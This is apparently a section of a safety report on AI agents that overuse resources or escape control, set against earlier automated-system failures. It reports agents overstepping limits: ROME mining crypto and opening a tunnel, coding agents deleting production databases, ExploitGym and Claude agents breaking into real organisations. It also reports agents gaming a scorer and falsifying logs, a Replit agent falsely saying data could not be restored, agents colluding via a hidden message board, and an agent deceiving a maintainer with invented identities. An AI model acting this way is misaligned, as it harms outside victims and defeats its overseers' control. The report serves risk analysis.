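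*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish overuse caused by agents' bad choices from overuse caused by demand that a resource cannot meet. In the study, four copies of a model had to maintain their own electricity supply from a shared energy store. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to preserve the store. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved it when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, their early requests averaged 1.21 times what the store could replace, and it was seriously depleted within five to seven rounds.

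Each agent could have reduced its demand or used its own battery. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the store if they had valued later rounds nearly as much as the current one, so the models' short-sightedness harmed their own goal. Better reasoning may not be enough to fix this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, SanctSim, in which reasoning-focused models were more likely to benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves.

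The agents in these simulations consumed their shared resources until nothing was left. Depletion limits consumption, but it comes too late to prevent harm. If the resource were a city's water supply, the damage would be done by the time the agents stopped.

### The ROME incident

The best-known report of an agent diverting real resources is *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team building an agent called ROME on Alibaba's computing infrastructure. It describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for digital money.

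The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had issued the commands. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, and in one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that can give an outside computer access to a protected machine. These actions were neither requested in the assigned tasks nor needed to complete them.

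Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider audience. Its headline goes further than the evidence, because the logs link the agent to the commands but do not establish why it issued them. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning but describes no goal that the mining served. The team also does not report how much computing power the agent diverted or how much the mining earned.

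Money and remote access are useful for almost any goal, so the incident looks more like power-seeking than anything in BioBlue or GovSim does. But the processors already belonged to the training system, and the paper does not report that the agent used any proceeds to obtain more. The case is good evidence that training can produce costly behaviour nobody requested, but weak evidence that the behaviour would have kept growing.

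### What would stop a runaway agent?

Money is the most immediate limit on today's agents. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an incident reported by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, in which an accounting agent found a corrupted ledger entry. The agent kept retrying the repair, made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000. At $50,000 an hour, an agent would need almost 230 years to spend $100 billion, so a runaway bill is unlikely to be a catastrophe in itself. The greater danger is what the agent does with the resources it buys, and this one also disrupted live business transactions.

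A budget stops an agent only if someone has set it up to cut off spending. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that 21 per cent of surveyed companies could not cut off an agent's spending in real time. Cognizant, a technology consultancy, found in its survey *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) that only 32 per cent of organisations had a safeguard that automatically halts an agent stuck in a loop. Companies could add both controls fairly cheaply.

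Even a strict budget does not limit an agent's use of resources that have no price, such as fish in an unregulated lake. It also fails if the agent can earn its own money. An agent that mined cryptocurrency and kept the proceeds could go on renting computers after its owner had stopped paying.

Energy and supply chains limit how much an agent can consume. More computing requires more electricity and chips, and an agent that wanted ten thousand pumps would have to wait for factories to make them. These delays give people time to question the orders, unless the suppliers are also automated and fill every one. Physical limits offer little protection when the agent already has enough equipment to cause a disaster. The grid controller can burn out existing transformers without acquiring new ones, and a spreading organism gets energy and materials from its surroundings.

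The last safeguard against runaway spending is an owner who notices it. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large servers for a job that a $5 to $10 monthly server could have done. Its owner owed $6,531 after 24 hours. An individual notices a bill like that, but a large company may not, especially if different departments watch the agents and the accounts. One firm reportedly spent $500 million on AI in a month, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*. The accounting agent's $50,000 would be 0.01 per cent of that.

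An owner has even less reason to intervene when the agent is profitable and the harm falls on other people. Suppose an agent pumps groundwater to irrigate a farming company's crops. The company's profits rise every month while its neighbours' wells run dry. The neighbours would have to discover the cause and persuade a court or regulator to stop the pumping before the water ran out.

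## What have earlier automated systems done when they ran out of control?

Automated systems much simpler than AI agents have run out of control many times, and investigators have reconstructed some of these failures almost minute by minute. The five cases below come from share trading, futures trading, computer networks, aviation and nuclear warning. In each case, a machine acted on its instructions or had a simple fault, and people's earlier decisions let the damage grow.

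### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing program, SMARS, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the cause to nine years earlier.

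SMARS split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, using a counter to stop once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 the firm installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

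When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight made an average of about 1,500 trades a second. By the time it stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

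Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

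The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

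Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that this was its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to have safeguards against erroneous orders. The main compliance deadline had passed a year before the accident.

### The Flash Crash, 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

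At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next, or about 4,500 if alarm pushed the volume to 50,000.

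Trading volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb, because traders can pass the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who acted as intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning.

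An automatic safeguard then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, share trading had no equivalent safeguard, and share prices kept falling after the pause in futures. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also placed the turning point at the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were nearly back to normal.

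The selling program followed its instructions, and people had chosen to give it no price limit. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the previous three days and found that the most active group of automated traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The crash therefore did not require any machine to malfunction. It is less certain how much the selling program contributed to the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but the researchers Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were of that kind.

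### The Morris worm, 1988

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was. According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment in his criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he designed the worm to use little computing time and escape notice.

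Too many copies of the worm on one computer would slow the computer down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris realised that administrators could block the worm by programming their computers to answer yes falsely, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer answered yes. He expected few extra copies to accumulate, because shutting down a computer removed them and people typically did that every week or two.

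The rule would have worked if the worm had checked each computer rarely. An infected computer checked once a day would have gained one or two extra copies before its next shutdown. If checked once a minute, it would have gained about 200 a day. Morris underestimated this rate, and each new copy sped up the growth by checking more computers. Within hours, many machines had slowed to a halt or crashed.

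Morris soon noticed the mistake. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from news about repairs. No organisation was responsible for coordinating the response. University experts found the main flaws within a day and published corrections. Most sites had removed the worm after two days, though Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, describes the disruption as lasting "many days".

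The often-repeated figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm is an extrapolation from the share of machines affected at one university. GAO also reports a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers and losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The worm did no lasting damage, but experts told GAO that slight changes could have made it erase files.

Morris wrote the worm and chose to release it, so the incident was partly misuse. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause the damage.

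### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

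In October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 falsely indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed about six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

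MCAS was slow compared with Knight's router. The Lion Air pilots had several minutes in which they could have cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches. A different crew had done so the day before, when the same plane developed the same fault, and had landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had assumed that crews would recognise the problem within seconds. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and they restored the power.

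Regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract.

### A nuclear false alarm, 1980

On 3 June 1980, displays at US military command posts falsely showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called off the alert after finding that the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles showed none. The same thing happened three days later.

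Investigators traced both alarms to a cheap computer chip that had failed in a communications system at NORAD, the North American air defence command. NORAD constantly sent test messages in which the number of attacking missiles was zero. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. The test messages had the same form as real warnings, and the system did not check them against the sensor data before displaying them.

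The computer could only display a warning. People would have had to decide to launch missiles in response, and the officers had independent evidence against the alarm. If the military had connected the display directly to the missiles, the same faulty chip could have started a nuclear war.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with so little slack that people cannot pause the process or isolate the failed part. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to correct an unexpected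 problem. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to foresee how it might fail. A nuclear power station has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interacting parts.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, is more hopeful in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control. A safe system stays within certain limits, and the person or program controlling it can enforce those limits only with accurate information and the means to act. An accident can therefore happen even if every component works as specified. Designers can look for unsafe actions in advance, including actions that continue for too long, and build in controls against them. Leveson and her colleagues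 have objected that Perrow was pessimistic partly because he concentrated on backup components, which are only one way of making a system safer.

Knight's accident seems to fit Perrow's description closely. The unused code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless on their own. But Leveson's approach identifies what SMARS lacked, which was information that the parent orders were complete and a limit on its output. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

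The two views differ most on whether an organisation will find such gaps before they cause harm. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Better controls were possible, by Leveson's argument, but Perrow's helps explain why firms often install them too late.

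Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test, because he gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, studied near misses with US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that they supported Perrow's theory more than they supported optimistic theories. But none of those near misses led to a nuclear war. Tight coupling can also be loosened, as the exchange did during the Flash Crash by pausing trading for five seconds.

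### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The clearest common factor is a lack of limits. Power Peg could send any number of orders, the fund's program could sell at any price, the worm could keep adding copies, and MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Adding limits would not have required intelligence in any of these systems. Speed mattered in the trading failures, the worm and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, but the 737 MAX pilots mainly lacked information. Knight's engineers also misread their situation, and their repair made it worse. NORAD's officers did better because they could compare the warning with other sensors.

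The losses also fell far short of this report's definition of catastrophe. Knight's loss was less than half a per cent of the definition's $100 billion, and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, rather than thousands. Most of the harm stopped soon after people disconnected a machine or an automatic safeguard paused it. Some of it was also reversible. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, for example.

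These failures also led to safeguards. Regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a single share after a sharp price move, and government agencies set up computer emergency response centres after the Morris worm. But more than a month after the worm, several software vendors had reportedly not corrected the flaws it used, according to GAO. In the weeks after the worm, intruders also broke into one group of computers because nobody had installed an existing correction for a flaw.

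The reassuring side of this record is weaker evidence about AI agents, because none of the five systems could plan or improvise. The worm had four ways of entering a computer, and once administrators had closed them, it could not look for a fifth. When the futures exchange paused trading, the fund's program could not sell. An agent with the same order to sell, and access to other markets, might have sold shares or related funds instead. It could do this without seeking power, just by treating the pause as an obstacle to finishing its task.

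Planning could also make some accidents less likely. An agent that understood what its customers wanted might have noticed that their orders were complete, or read the 97 e-mails. But people who rely on a cut-off switch need to know what the system will do when they use it. The worm copied itself on every seventh yes because Morris had anticipated one way of stopping it and programmed a response. A planning agent could devise such a response itself, after its operators started trying to stop it.

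## What damage have AI agents done so far?

AI agents have deleted companies' databases, interrupted services and broken into outside organisations' systems. Public accounts of the incidents below mention no deaths, and owners recovered much of the deleted data. Unlike the Morris worm or the trading programs, these agents could look for another route when something blocked them, and in the break-ins of 2026 they did so repeatedly.

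### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. The agent deleted his live production database, then told him that a rollback could not restore it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and he wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. The false advice could have done more harm than the deletion, because an owner who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

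When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated the disaster 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. These answers are poor evidence about causes, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on new code could not reach live data. It also started building a mode in which the agent only plans. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation and, according to NDTV, said that users can restore Replit's backups with one click. A few days later, Vanlightly came across a smaller case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was experimenting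 with it.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, from the coding company Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It deleted the database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted both. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, the agent used an access token with broad permissions.

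The founder, Jeremy Crane, published his account as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The "confession" was a list of the safety rules the agent had broken, which it wrote when asked to explain itself. Crane blamed systemic failures at two vendors, because a single mistake by an agent should not have been able to delete both a database and its backups. The disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane and Railway both say the data is back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and Railway has since patched its safeguards.

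In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had asked about it.

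These two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny it. The broad permissions explain how the deletion was possible, but not why a person or an agent chose to delete a working environment. A better test would be whether agents make such choices more often than engineers do, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence of that.

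The agents at Replit and Amazon already had the access they needed to do the damage, so neither had to seek power. It is harder to tell which kind of recklessness caused these deletions, because indifference, lack of foresight and gambling can all lead an agent to run the same command.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what staff of METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found when they examined the agents' messages and reasoning.

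The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a particular weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not allow what the task requires. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

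OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages in an internal service for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the software.

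The agents could have submitted those flags and stopped, but some had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the intended weakness. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents began trying to break into the platform, and about 700 took part in all, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

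OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because the flags they already had would have passed.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Most of the others ran an internal research model. After Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and had full administrator access to a research cluster there by 19 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

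### Recklessness or power-seeking?

Wijk and colleagues looked for motives in the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and had AI software tag every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
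| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly meant to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. In both accounts, the goal was to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

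The tags are rough. They were produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The investigators also found that the tags tended to reflect the viewpoint of whichever agent was being reviewed, so they may be too charitable.

The agents' reasoning gives clearer evidence of whether they knew they were out of bounds. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. By the test that Shah and colleagues use, this conduct counts as misalignment because the agents could predict that people would object to it.

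The agents did show some concern about harm. One decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, though it kept using the stolen credentials. When another proposed e-mailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). A few agents refused to take part. Most of the agents behaved as if w, the weight on damage in the grid controller's formula, were above zero but much too small.

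None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent considered doing so in only three to six of about 1,300 transcripts. Some of those agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it.

The incident also included small-scale power-seeking. Two-thirds of the tagged agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and gathered any access that might help the "collective". But the agents wanted these resources to pass a test, and neither account describes a plan to gain control over people.

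The evidence is mixed on whether agents concealed their actions or resisted correction, either of which would suggest something closer to a takeover. Agents falsified log entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but rarely about hiding from people.

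In early July, OpenAI blocked a route by which agents had gained administrator access to the software service, and rebuilding the service also cleared an earlier message board. By 8 July, when OpenAI had finished the repair, agents in new test runs had set up another board and regained access to the internet. These agents faced the same kind of problem as their predecessors and solved it again, so their success is only weak evidence that they were trying to avoid correction. The effect on the people doing the repair was still much the same as if the agents had been resisting it.

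### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In each case, the model was playing a capture-the-flag game against a fictional target, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments.

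In the first case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic says the model did so because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but also reports that only two of the four runs contained that reasoning.

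In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The model needed an e-mail address to create an account, and the e-mail service required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to buy one, then found another provider. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not known existed, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.

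Early in that run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Shah and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a trading system sincerely believes that its insider trading is legitimate. A false belief that happens to permit the most effective plan is a worse sign than an ordinary gap in knowledge, particularly if training has rewarded such beliefs. Anthropic does not claim to know whether training has done so, but it says that going to such lengths was less than ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

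In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later determined that the application was unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and it found no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own. That fairly describes the models' motives, but it is less reassuring about recklessness, because an agent can be reckless without having a goal of its own. Anthropic sees a hopeful but uncertain sign in the fact that only the newest model stopped unprompted. However, each model faced a different situation, and even the newest had already broken in by the time it stopped.

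### Deceiving a stranger

Tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) led to the sustained deception of someone outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had connected the agents to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents working on AISI's cybersecurity challenges began to act against real people and organisations.

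In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents harmed anyone. It called the incident its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

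This differs from scheming because the agent deceived a bystander to finish a task its overseers had set. The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, just as the Claude models thought the companies they attacked were. Either way, a cautious stranger who did not know they were part of an AI test prevented the harm.

### How often does this happen?

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. The runs covered two challenges, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Overall, 8.2 per cent of runs included an unsanctioned action, but the rate differed greatly between models. If AISI had split the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned actions in roughly half of its runs.

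| Setting | What counts as an event | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in cyber tests, most of them meant to be offline | A run that broke into a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| Seven models in AISI's cyber tests, with open internet access | A run with an unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% |
| OpenAI's agents already using the message board before the attack | An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | More than 90% of 533 agents | Over 90% |

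The AISI rate is almost 2,000 times the Anthropic rate, but the difference is weak evidence of how careful the models were. Every agent in AISI's runs could reach the internet. Most of the Claude runs probably gave the model no way to reach it, so they count as uneventful regardless of what the model would have done with access. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas all six runs Anthropic counted were successful break-ins.

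The OpenAI figure has the opposite problem, because it covers only agents that had already found the message board and stayed active on it, many of them because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5 per cent of the total. The high rate on the board still matters because it shows that few agents there did not join once the attack had become the common project.

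All three rates come from tests in which the agent's task was to break into something, usually without the safeguards that ship with a product. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were assessing their own products, but if they are right, the rates above are much higher than what a customer would see.

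The database deletions are closer to ordinary use, but nobody has published how many times coding agents have worked on live systems without incident. The three or four well-known cases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

### What the public record leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from organisations that chose to disclose it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, who concentrated on the last week. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the later intrusion into its own network. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the investigators say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where the text notes it. They could not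 run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

Most earlier signs of trouble fell outside those limits. An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, during training. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other third-party environments.

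There are probably many more incidents than these. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and open the worst to independent inquiry. Organisations can also only report the incidents they notice, and how long they took to notice varied widely. AISI's monitoring picked up strange network traffic within three days of the first unsanctioned activity. Anthropic found its cases on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The two victims it had reached had not detected anything.

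When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they first ran code on its servers on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and the company did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until the next day.

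## What happens when many copies of one model make the same mistake?

If many copies of one model make the same mistake at the same time, errors that would be tolerable on their own can add up to a disaster. When an agent deletes one company's database, the company can call in specialists to restore it, and its customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. But if agents do this at 10,000 companies on the same morning, there are too few specialists to help them all, and the customers may have nowhere else to go.

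### Why copies fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. They often have the same instructions and tools, and receive the same updates on the same day. They may also encounter the same trigger, such as a false news story or a change to widely used software.

Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides on reliability engineering, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, attribute such failures to a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that fault. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures and maintenance staff. Two copies of a model can share all of these, not just some of them as two pumps from the same factory do.

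Copies can also fail together because they influence one another, as the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did. Engineers call this a cascade if one component's failure causes the next, and a common-cause failure if components fail directly from a shared fault. Cutting the links between agents would stop an error from spreading, but it wouldn't stop copies from each reaching the same bad decision independently.

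*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents running the same model have the same blind spots, so an agent that receives another's error is less likely to notice it. It cites a study by Barrak of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The team's structure also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another route, while teams that worked in sequence or under a chain of command completed about 3 per cent.

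### Ten failures or ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each face a decision, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a harmful choice. The expected number of harmful choices is 10, whether or not the copies tend to make them together. If the copies choose independently, the actual number will be between 4 and 16 about 96 per cent of the time. If they always choose alike, there will usually be no harmful choices, but one time in a thousand all 10,000 copies will make one.

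| | Copies fail independently | Copies always choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 30 failures | Less than 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Expected damage, if damage equals the number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Expected damage, if damage equals the square of that number | 110 | 100,000 |

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail in different ways. One might have a 0.1 per cent chance of making a harmful choice on every input, while the other always causes harm on one input in a thousand and never on the rest. Testers who try each input once and report only the overall rate would not be able to tell these models apart. They would have to repeat the inputs on which a model failed.

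Correlation does not change the expected damage if each failure costs the same amount regardless of the others. It matters when damage grows faster than the number of failures, for example because each failure uses up spare capacity or expert help that the others need. If damage grows with the square of the number, the expected damage is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) + (N × p)²

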